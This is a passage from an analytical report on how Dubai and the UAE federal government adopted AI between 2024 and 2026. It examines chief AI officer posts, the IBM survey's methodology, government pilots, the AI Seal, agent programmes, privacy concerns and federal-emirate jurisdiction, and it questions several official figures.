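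The other worry is that the post overlaps with existing jobs. An AI project needs data, computing and security, and most large organisations already have people in charge of each. The IBM report, which strongly favours the post, advises chief AI officers to distinguish their role from those of other executives. It also warns that an AI team that duplicates existing technology staff can turn into a "shadow IT department" and make systems harder to integrate. Digital Dubai adds another possible overlap, because its remit covers the whole government.

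Middle East AI News asked whether all these entities need a chief AI officer. The case is easier to make for Dubai Police than for the Protocol Department. The American rules allow a lower-grade officer at small agencies, and Dubai could do something similar or let several small entities share an officer. The lack of a public mandate seems to me the most serious of these objections, because a clear mandate would also settle most of the overlaps.

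### The IBM survey

The closest thing to quantitative evidence for the post is the survey behind the IBM report. IBM conducted the survey with DFF and the consultancy Oxford Economics in early 2025. Of the more than 2,300 organisations they approached, 26% had a chief AI officer. They collected responses from 624 chief AI officers or equivalents in 22 countries and 21 industries, of whom 61% controlled their organisation's AI budget and 57% reported directly to the chief executive or the board.

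The headline result is that organisations with a chief AI officer get a 10% greater return on their AI spending. This figure is hard to interpret because the comparison requires data from organisations without an officer, and the methodology section describes no such group. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show that the officers caused the difference, because companies that are already good at AI may be more likely to create the post. The researchers also used a purposive sample, picking respondents to cover certain industries and regions instead of drawing them at random.

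A second result has a similar weakness. Officers in organisations that run AI centrally, or from a central hub that supports teams elsewhere, reported a 36% higher return than those in decentralised ones. But in the same report, 40% of organisations with an AI pilot in just one function were decentralised, compared with 10% of those that had scaled AI across the business. The higher return could therefore come from being further along with AI, which may also lead organisations to centralise it.

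Of the officers surveyed, 68% start AI projects even when they can't assess the impact. In the UAE the share was 74%, according to IBM's *CAIOs Key to AI Success* (2025), the press release for the study. UAE officers were more likely than others to control the AI budget (79%), but 76% of UAE organisations were still at the pilot stage in early 2025, compared with 60% globally.

The UAE group may also have been small. IBM's release does not give the group's size, but the dozen percentages it reports about UAE officers and their organisations would all fit a group of 42, as well as some larger sizes. In a group of 42, one person's answer moves a result by more than two percentage points, and the gap between 74% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

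Both sponsors had a stake in a favourable result. IBM sells AI software and consulting, and the report opens with a page about IBM's services. DFF oversees the selection of Dubai's officers through DCAI, whose director, Saeed Al Falasi, is the report's first listed author. In the press release he said the study "reinforces that CAIOs are strategic enablers". Neither the report nor the release gives separate results for Dubai's government, so the survey cannot show whether the 22 appointments improved anything there.

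## How Dubai's government has tested and used AI, 2024 to 2026

Dubai's government was testing AI well before it appointed chief AI officers. In September 2023, seven months before the blueprint, DCAI started a programme for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. DCAI partnered with Dubai Future Accelerators, a DFF scheme that brings in companies to work with government entities. Officials later presented many figures from this work as results, but most are forecasts or come from other countries.

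### From 183 ideas to 75 pilots

The fullest account is Dubai Future Foundation's *15 AI Use Cases in Government*, published in April 2025. DCAI first asked 33 government entities about their most pressing problems and turned the answers into 183 possible uses of generative AI. AI companies then had three months to test products with government staff in a "sandbox" (a test environment). They ran 75 pilots, and the report presents 15 of them.

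Older accounts give smaller numbers. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *DCAI Impact Report* (2024) lists 104 use cases, 72 approved pilots and an eight-week programme. DCAI may have collected 183 ideas and put only 104 to the companies. The dates are harder to reconcile. The impact report dates the launch of the 72 pilots to November 2023, but according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence hosts AI Majlis for 33 government teams*, from March 2024, the eight-week programme had only recently ended and the 72 projects "will be developed".

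A "pilot" could be anything from a demonstration to a trial with real customers. None of these publications lists all the pilots, and none reports how many people used them or how many went into regular service.

Residents can use DubaiAI, a chatbot that Digital Dubai built with DCAI to answer questions about the city, from health care to transport. The impact report credits the chatbot to the 72 pilots but gives its launch date as 11 October 2023, a month before the pilots. If both dates are right, the chatbot can't be a result of the pilots.

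DCAI finished a second round in December 2025, with 1,300 applications from around the world and 105 use cases from more than 20 entities. Companies tested tools including assistants for call-centre staff, a symptom checker for patients and a system for deploying ambulances. They keep all rights to their software. Dubai Media Office reported a demonstration day but no test results, such as whether ambulances arrived sooner.

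### Customer service and lost property

The first of the 15 published cases is customer service. DFF proposes chatbots, virtual assistants and digital human avatars to answer routine questions, so staff have time for harder ones.

The projected gains all come from one paragraph, with no citation, about what AI "could" do in Dubai. Processing times would fall by up to 50% and response times by up to 80%, and AI would resolve about 45% of cases without a human. Satisfaction would rise by 40% and productivity by 15–30%. The closest figures with a source come from Zendesk, a company that sells customer service software, which says AI tools can handle up to 80% of routine inquiries and cut response times by 70%.

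The chapter does not identify any pilot, the entity that ran it or the number of users, so the 50% figure is a projection of unknown origin. It is also very hard to disprove, because even a 2% cut in a department's processing times would be consistent with "up to 50%".

Finders of lost property in Dubai must hand it to the police within 48 hours, and owners can report a loss through the Dubai Police app. But staff sometimes label items wrongly. If they record a kandora (the long robe that many Emirati men wear) as a shirt, the system may not match it with the owner's report. The proposed search engine would compare descriptions or photographs with the database and find matches despite a wrong label.

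DFF predicts that the lost-and-found system "will triple" the number of returned items and reduce phone inquiries by 30%. The text next to the prediction gives a "300% increase", which would mean four times as many items, not three. Neither prediction has a citation, and the chapter's only two sources are an aviation news site and a web page about virtual lost-and-found services. The Arabic edition describes the gains as "expected". The system is described as being for "Dubai Police, or any other entity", so probably no one had installed it. Once the police have such a system, they could test the forecast by publishing the share of lost items they returned in the year before and the year after.

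DCAI's press release dropped much of the remaining caution. It appears in TahawulTech's *Dubai govt achieves major efficiency gains through AI*, and it lists some of these figures as "key successes". Several look different beside the closest match in the report:

| Press release | Closest match in the report |
|---|---|
| 300% increase in recovered lost items | A forecast for a proposed system |
| 94.6% improvement in the accuracy of multilingual government texts | 94.61% accuracy for software that reads Carolingian minuscule, a medieval European script |
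| 60% of users prefer AI-supported services | 60% of citizens in the United States strongly prefer digital channels |
| 30% reduction in financial errors | A reduction that AI monitoring of spending "could lead to" |

If these matches are right, the figures for text accuracy and customer preference are unrelated to Dubai's pilots. DFF is more candid in the report's closing notes, where it says that it used generative AI to help write the text and compile global statistics, and that it expected further pilots to validate the practical lessons.

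### How many systems are in use?

Many of the 100-plus use cases in the first Dubai State of AI Report were operational in April 2025 and others were in development, according to Dubai Media Office, which did not say how many were in each group.

When Digital Dubai launched the second edition in November 2026, it reported that more than 90 AI applications were running in 20 government entities, according to Emarat Al Youm's *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). This count is firmer than the 2025 figure, which included unfinished systems, so it doesn't mean that use has fallen. But 33 entities had taken part in the accelerator three years earlier. If the new count is complete, at least 13 of them still had no AI application in regular use.

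Another official figure is hard to reconcile with this one. In April 2026 Digital Dubai said it had used a new planning framework internally to guide the deployment of more than 100 AI systems, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*. Digital Dubai alone would then have more AI systems than 20 entities together have applications. Perhaps it counts small internal tools as systems but not as applications.

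Ali Al Khajah, chief AI officer at the Digital Dubai Government Establishment, described some of the tools in an interview with Gulf News. With Madinati, residents photograph a problem in the city, and the software identifies it and writes the complaint. A procurement tool analyses the strengths and weaknesses of suppliers' proposals. Tools for recruitment and staff training reportedly save up to 90% of administrative time, but the article doesn't explain how this was measured.

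The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government and the government's human resources department surveyed more than 2,400 Dubai government employees. Only 16% of respondents considered themselves advanced or expert users of generative AI, although 64% of senior managers used it at least weekly, according to Middle East AI News' *Senior managers in Dubai government use GenAI tools weekly* (2025). Many departments lacked training and ethical guidance. These findings are self-reported, and weekly use is weak evidence that the work improved.

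### The AI policy for government entities

Digital Dubai and DFF launched an AI Policy for Government Entities in the same week as the survey. It covers all government departments and has four principles, which the announcements don't define but which have fairly standard meanings:

- **Explainability:** people can find out why a system produced a particular output.
- **Human-centricity:** systems serve people's needs.
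- **Interoperability:** systems in different entities work together.
- **Proactive regulation:** the government sets rules before problems occur.

What an entity must do to comply is much less clear. Dubai Media Office describes a "unified governance framework" with ethical considerations in every phase of deployment. Neither its report nor the longer press release on Zawya mentions a compulsory impact assessment, a public register of systems, a way for residents to appeal, a body that checks compliance or a penalty for non-compliance. The policy may contain some of these, but its text does not appear to be public.

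Dubai already had ethical guidance before the 2025 policy. *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, from Digital Dubai's predecessor Smart Dubai, calls for AI that is fair, accountable, transparent and explainable, and comes with a tool that developers use to assess their own work. The 2025 policy would be a clear advance if it required entities to do something that an outsider could check.

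Some entities have also written their own rules. Dubai Culture's *ISO 42001 AI policy*, named after an international standard for managing AI, commits the culture authority to assess and reduce the risks of its AI systems. It also commits the authority to follow a central policy, the AI Security Policy of the Dubai Electronic Security Center (DESC), the emirate's cybersecurity body. The document does not show how well staff follow these rules.

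### The AI Seal for suppliers

The government also tries to control quality through its suppliers. On 20 January 2025, DCAI launched the Dubai AI Seal, a certificate for trusted AI companies (Dubai Protocol, *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launches 'AI Seal'*, 2025). One aim is to prevent "AI washing", in which companies sell ordinary software as AI. *UAE goes AI* (Varghese, 2025) reported that certification was voluntary and free, and that 325 companies had applied by 15 May 2025.

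In October 2025 Dubai's Department of Finance urged government entities to give AI contracts only to certified companies. It is unclear whether this is a legal requirement. Officials use both "urged" and "requirement" in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers*. They cite Article 15 of a 2020 law, which restricts government contracts to companies that are licensed and registered in the UAE and authorised to supply what the government is buying. That law predates the certification by more than four years. Still, most government entities will probably comply, because the department supervises their finances.

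The seal has six tiers, from E up to S, and S means "the highest impact on Dubai's AI economy", according to The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025). The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* page lists the criteria as a company's services, specialist staff, partnerships, existing projects, and standards for data security, transparency and accountability. The finance department's list omits those standards. A high tier may therefore reflect a company's size and economic importance more than the safety of its products.

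DCAI also certifies companies rather than individual systems, so a company with a seal can still supply a chatbot that gives wrong answers. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told The National that the idea was right but could lose its value if certification became "a box-ticking exercise".

### The AI Integration Matrix

Digital Dubai published its AI Integration Matrix in April 2026 for entities that don't know where to begin with AI. The matrix sorts use cases by whether they serve staff or the public, and by whether the system carries out tasks or provides information. Those that provide information use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them.

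| | Provides information (RAG) | Carries out tasks (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| **For staff** | Answers questions from the entity's own records | Supports internal operations |
| **For the public** | Answers questions about services | Delivers services interactively |

The matrix does not rank use cases. Dubai Media Office mentions "structured prioritisation methodologies" but describes only the four categories. A department choosing between an agent that processes invoices and one that handles leave requests would find both in the same category, so it would need another criterion, such as cost, number of users or the harm an error would do. Al Khajah told Gulf News that Digital Dubai chooses projects by their impact on costs, time and people's happiness, but he gave no formula for weighing these.

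Sorting can still help an entity notice that it is about to buy a second tool for the same job, and Digital Dubai reports less overlap between its own projects. The categories also give a rough idea of risk, since an employee may catch a mistake in an internal search result, while an agent that deals directly with the public could act on a mistake before anyone notices.

### From chatbots to agents

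In October 2026 DFF started a programme to develop government services that use AI agents. DCAI runs the programme with Digital Dubai and DESC. According to Al Bayan, they plan to assess more than 300 use cases with 33 entities and develop the most suitable with companies that hold the AI Seal. These use cases are candidates for development, unlike the 90 applications in use. The federal government has a separate target for AI agents.

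Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent initiative on 18 November 2026, at that year's AI Retreat. Residents would tell one assistant what they need, and agents would complete the procedures across departments. Someone moving house might make a single request instead of contacting each office. *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* (Saseendran, 2026) reports the approval of an initiative and gives no date for a public service, despite the word “launches” in its headline.

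He did launch 93 other agents that day. They handle human resources, finance and procurement tasks in the government's shared resource planning system. Officials expect them to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year across 85 entities, save over 812,000 working hours and cut costs by more than AED 151 million.

These totals imply a saving of about 86 seconds per task (812,000 hours times 3,600 seconds, divided by 34 million) and about AED 186, or $51, per hour saved. Most of the tasks must therefore be small, such as checking a line on an invoice or answering a question about leave, where a saving of 86 seconds is plausible.

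The AED 151 million is probably the value of the 812,000 hours, not a separate benefit. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, 812,000 hours is about 450 jobs, or roughly five per entity. The money works out to AED 186 an hour, or about AED 335,000 a year for each job. That looks like the cost of employing someone, so the planners may have multiplied the hours by an average staff cost. If so, the government will spend less only if it employs fewer people, hires more slowly or pays for less overtime. Staff could use the time for other work, which would be a real gain but would not cut costs by AED 151 million.

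If each error takes half an hour to correct, an error rate of just under 5% would cancel out the forecast saving of 812,000 hours, unless the forecast already allows for corrections. Saseendran does not report an expected error rate or the cost of building and running the agents.

All three totals are expectations. To confirm them, Digital Dubai would have to time a sample of tasks before and after the change, including the minutes staff spend checking the agents' work. It could switch the agents on in some entities earlier than in others and compare the two groups. It would also have to show the AED 151 million saving in actual spending, after subtracting the cost of the software, preferably with figures from an outside auditor.

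### Privacy, surveillance and errors

The main objection to these uses of AI is that residents can't switch police forces or land departments, as they could switch companies, when one misuses data or makes mistakes. The City AI Agent increases these risks because it needs records from several departments to complete procedures across them. Information that someone gave one office for one purpose could become part of a much fuller profile, and several departments could act on the same misread document.

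As enacted, the main federal privacy law (Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021) does not apply to government data or to government authorities that control or process personal data. Residents therefore can't rely on it to challenge how a department's AI system uses their records.

Police use of AI is the most sensitive case. In the Dubai Future Foundation report, Dubai Police features in the lost-property proposal and in a chapter on accessibility. That chapter describes 24-hour smart police stations where AI interprets sign language and provides transcripts for people with speech or hearing impairments. Of the 15 cases, the closest to surveillance is customs software that monitors cargo data and checks X-ray images for weapons. None covers facial recognition or the analysis of street-camera footage, so residents can't learn from them how the police use AI to identify people or how often it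 misidentifies someone.

The government responds that it builds in safeguards from the start, and it can point to the AI policy's principles and DESC's rules. In the October announcement, DESC's chief executive, Yousef Al Shaibani, said cybersecurity must be part of every stage, from planning to operation. He added that DESC's information security regulation and AI Security Policy help entities adopt AI without compromising data protection, Al Bayan reported.

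DESC's role in the agent programme is a good sign, since an agent with access to payroll or procurement records would be a valuable target for hackers. But security rules mainly keep outsiders away from the data. They do much less for a resident who objects to how the department itself uses it, or whose application an agent has wrongly rejected. That person needs to know that AI was involved, get an explanation and have an official review the decision. The principle of explainability covers part of this, but only if departments must give an explanation when someone asks.

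## Dubai's plan and the UAE's federal AI strategy, 2017 to 2026

The UAE had a federal AI minister and a national AI strategy years before Dubai launched its blueprint. Sheikh Mohammed, as prime minister, created the post in a reshuffle covered by The National's *New UAE Cabinet Members, as announced by Sheikh Mohammed*. In October 2017 Omar Al Olama became the world's first minister of state for AI. He still holds the post, and his title now also includes the digital economy and remote work. Khaleej Times reported that the Cabinet also formed a UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence to apply the technology in various sectors.

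The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031 aims to make the UAE one of the world's leading nations in AI by that year. Its objectives include increasing AI's contribution to the economy and, according to The National's *New AI chief role in UAE federal units reflects long-term strategy*, attracting and training people for jobs that AI makes possible. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* dates the strategy's launch to 2017, while The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* says the country adopted it in early 2019. Both could be right if the government announced the strategy in 2017 and approved a fuller version in 2019.

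"One of the leading nations" is a vague goal, because a government can choose the ranking that suits it. In September 2026 the Cabinet reported that the UAE already ranked first worldwide in an "AI adoption index", but it did not name the index's publisher.

### Why Dubai can have its own AI plan

The UAE constitution, which dates from 1971, lists the federation's powers and leaves the rest to the emirates. In the official English text, UAE Legislation's *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, the division works as follows:

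- **Article 120:** the federation alone makes and carries out policy on matters such as defence, currency, immigration, education, public health and telephone services.
- **Article 121:** the federation alone makes the main laws on matters such as labour, banking, companies and intellectual property, but the emirates can carry them out.
- **Articles 116 and 122:** each emirate keeps all other powers.

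Neither list of federal powers includes AI or the internal running of an emirate's departments, so Dubai needs no federal permission to appoint AI officers or buy a chatbot.

The division is less clear in practice. Article 120 makes electricity and public health federal matters, yet Dubai has its own electricity and health authorities. Dubai's AI campus also depends on federal law because it is in a financial free zone. Under Article 121, the federation decides how these zones are set up and how far federal laws apply in them.

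Federal law also has priority. Under Article 151, a Dubai rule that conflicts with a federal law is void to the extent of the conflict, and Article 125 requires the emirates to carry out federal laws. But the federation could hardly impose an AI law on Dubai against its ruler's wishes. Federal laws need the approval of the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates. Its substantive decisions require five votes, which must include those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to Simmons's account of the UAE for the Forum of Federations.

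Whether a federal AI measure binds Dubai therefore depends on whom it addresses. A law or resolution on driverless cars, for example, can apply to everyone in the country, but a Cabinet plan for how ministries do their own work creates no duty for Dubai Municipality.

### What ties the two plans together

No formal link between the blueprint and the federal AI strategy appears to be public. The blueprint's launch text cites D33, Dubai's economic agenda, but does not mention the federal strategy.

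The personal links are much stronger, since several people hold posts at both levels:

| | Dubai | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid | Ruler | Vice president and prime minister |
| Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed | Crown prince; chairs the Executive Council and DFF's trustees | Deputy prime minister and defence minister |
| Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed | First deputy ruler | Deputy prime minister and finance minister |
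| Omar Al Olama | Deputy managing director of DFF in 2024 | AI minister; head of the AI and data authority |

Al Olama also became director-general of the Prime Minister's Office while AI minister, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces cabinet reshuffle*. Sheikh Hamdan's federal posts seem to be newer than the blueprint. When he appointed Dubai's AI officers in June 2024, the Dubai Protocol Department listed only his Dubai titles. By September he was attending federal events as deputy prime minister.

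The overlap extends to senior officials. In April 2026 the Cabinet named DFF's chief executive, Khalfan Belhoul, to the board of the Emirates Development Bank, and the secretary-general of Dubai's Executive Council to the committee for free trade negotiations. In November 2025 ministers and senior officials from federal and local entities attended a meeting of the Ministerial Development Council together for the first time, Dubai Protocol reported.

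These links make the plans easier to coordinate, but they also make it harder for an outsider to tell who decided what. For example, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* lists Sheikh Hamdan under both his federal and Dubai titles at a review of a federal project. The office also publishes federal Cabinet news, so a reader can easily mistake a federal target for a Dubai one.

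### Chief AI officers in the federal ministries

The federal Cabinet created its own chief AI officer posts on 15 May 2024, 16 days after Dubai launched the blueprint. The decision covered "ministries and federal entities", according to Aletihad's *UAE Cabinet approves National Youth Agenda 2031* (2024), so it did not apply to Dubai's departments. The new officers were to plan their entities' use of AI, promote good practice and help govern the technology. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a guide to using generative AI in government work.

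Dubai named its 22 chief AI officers on 9 June. The federal government selected its own in September, at an event described in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid meets Chief AI Officers in UAE Government*.

Dubai was therefore first to announce the post and to fill it. The federal government could have copied Dubai, but 16 days is a short time to develop a new post and get Cabinet approval for it. It seems more likely that officials prepared both versions at the same time, especially as Sheikh Mohammed and Al Olama had roles in both governments. Both governments may also have borrowed the idea from the US rules of March 2024.

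### An AI adviser to the Cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies, according to Dubai Protocol. He said it would analyse decisions as they were made and give technical advice.

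The measure probably covers only federal companies, because Sheikh Mohammed presented it as one of several changes to the UAE government. However, the phrase "government companies" could also include companies that Dubai owns.

In September 2026, eight months after the promised start, the Cabinet approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, social and environmental effects of proposals and make recommendations from an approved set of sources. They serve the Cabinet and a ministerial council but have no stated role in Dubai's Executive Council. It is unclear whether this is the system promised in 2025.

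### The target of 50% in two years

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced the largest federal AI project, which would move 50% of the government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. He said ministers and directors general would be judged on how quickly they adopted the change. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs its taskforce. Sheikh Mansour also chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, formerly the Ministerial Development Council, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

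The target applies to the federal government only. The April announcement describes a phased introduction "across ministries and federal entities", and Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026) reports that Al Gergawi presented the plan in May as a system for the federal government. Some press coverage was less exact, such as The National (2026), which wrote of "half of all government services", a description that would include Dubai's.

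Dubai's own programme for private companies, launched in May, has the same two-year deadline and includes training for business councils, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector*. Dubai's departments may still feel some pressure from the federal target, because the prime minister who judges ministers on it is also Dubai's ruler.

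It isn't clear what the federal government will count towards the 50%. Federal entities offered 1,633 digital services in 2025 and completed more than 308 million digital transactions. Moving 817 of those services to agents would meet a target based on the number of services, but if they were the least used, most transactions would still work as before. "Sectors" and "operations" are even harder to count than services.

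The Cabinet approved an implementation framework in May. Each ministry and federal entity must form a team under its minister or head, set targets and choose indicators to measure progress, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. These duties do not apply to Dubai's entities.

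Fifty federal entities then began work with a three-month phase to identify and launch uses for agentic AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. Middle East AI News reported that an August workshop extended the project to policymaking under the principle "human leads, AI enables". This principle is more cautious than the April announcement, in which Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI that can act "without human intervention". The government does not appear to have published how close it is to its 50% target.

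### The federal authority for AI and data

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. Al Olama leads the authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet. It combines the federal AI office, the data office and the digital government section of the telecoms regulator, according to *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026). Its tasks include drafting legislation, managing government data platforms and "ensuring alignment between federal and local entities".

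The last task gives the authority some connection to Dubai, though "alignment" could mean anything from regular meetings to compulsory standards. Ata reports no power to give orders to an emirate's department. The authority could gain influence over Dubai by drafting a federal law, but the Supreme Council would still have to approve it.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* argues that the authority has to speed up adoption while developing safeguards, such as bias tests and audits of AI models. These jobs can conflict. If an audit shows that an agent wrongly rejects applications, the authority may have to delay a project it is supposed to promote.

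### The November strategy and FedAI

On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and a shared platform called FedAI (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). In addition to the 50% target, the strategy aims to halve the time needed to complete operations and develop strategies, improve the "quality and accuracy" of the government's work by 90%, and run at least 90% of its agent systems on secure government infrastructure (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

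The accuracy target is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a department already gets 95% of its decisions right, its accuracy cannot rise by 90%. Officials may mean 90% fewer errors, a demanding but measurable goal that would cut that department's error rate from 5% to 0.5%.

FedAI is meant to let entities build, run and share AI systems on secure infrastructure, so that they don't each have to pay for their own version. The government announced the first 17 partners on 27 November. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) names six of them: Arabic.AI, the telecoms group e&, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud.

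Gokulan writes that FedAI serves "government entities", but Wamda and Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) both specify federal entities. Dubai's departments therefore have no apparent duty to use the platform, and it is unclear whether they could join voluntarily. This is easy to miss because the announcement came from Sheikh Hamdan, on X, and Emirates 24|7's *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses launch of UAE Government AI partnership network* (2026) introduces him first as Dubai's crown prince.

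### Federal rules that do reach Dubai

Federal policy affects Dubai more directly through rules for particular sectors. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved an AI curriculum for all public and private schools in the UAE, including Dubai's private schools. It also passed a resolution on testing, registering and licensing autonomous vehicles nationwide.

In May the Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in the health sector, covering licensing, safety, legal liability and patients' rights. If it comes into force, the law would override any conflicting Dubai rules. It would probably affect hospitals in Dubai far more than the 50% target does.

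The Cabinet has approved a policy for sharing service data between federal and local entities, so that people need to provide information only once. A separate Cabinet office will use AI to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, according to Dubai Media Office. The system would include Dubai's laws, but this would not in itself give the federation power to change them.

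### Abu Dhabi, competition and duplication

Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, has a third programme. Its Digital Strategy 2025–2027, launched in January 2025, aims to create the world's first fully AI-powered government by 2027. The emirate has also started an initiative with OpenAI to speed up public services, according to a headline that Gulf News ran alongside Gokulan's article. The separate programmes could be useful competition, because each emirate can try its own methods, keep failures local and copy what works elsewhere. They could also mean that the governments are paying several times for the same tools. Soliman (2026), in *Emirates of AI*, an analysis for the US Chamber of Commerce, treats Dubai's AI platform as part of the national effort, which makes the programmes look more unified than their separate targets suggest. The case for competition is strongest for tools used inside departments,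 but officials can only copy what works if governments publish comparable results, and most of Dubai's published figures are forecasts. Duplication is a bigger risk for public assistants. Dubai approved its City AI Agent in November 2026, and the federal government plans to offer its own assistant, Mira, from March 2027. Someone moving to Dubai needs a residence visa from the federal government and an electricity connection from the emirate, and would have to arrange them separately if the two assistants cannot exchange requests.
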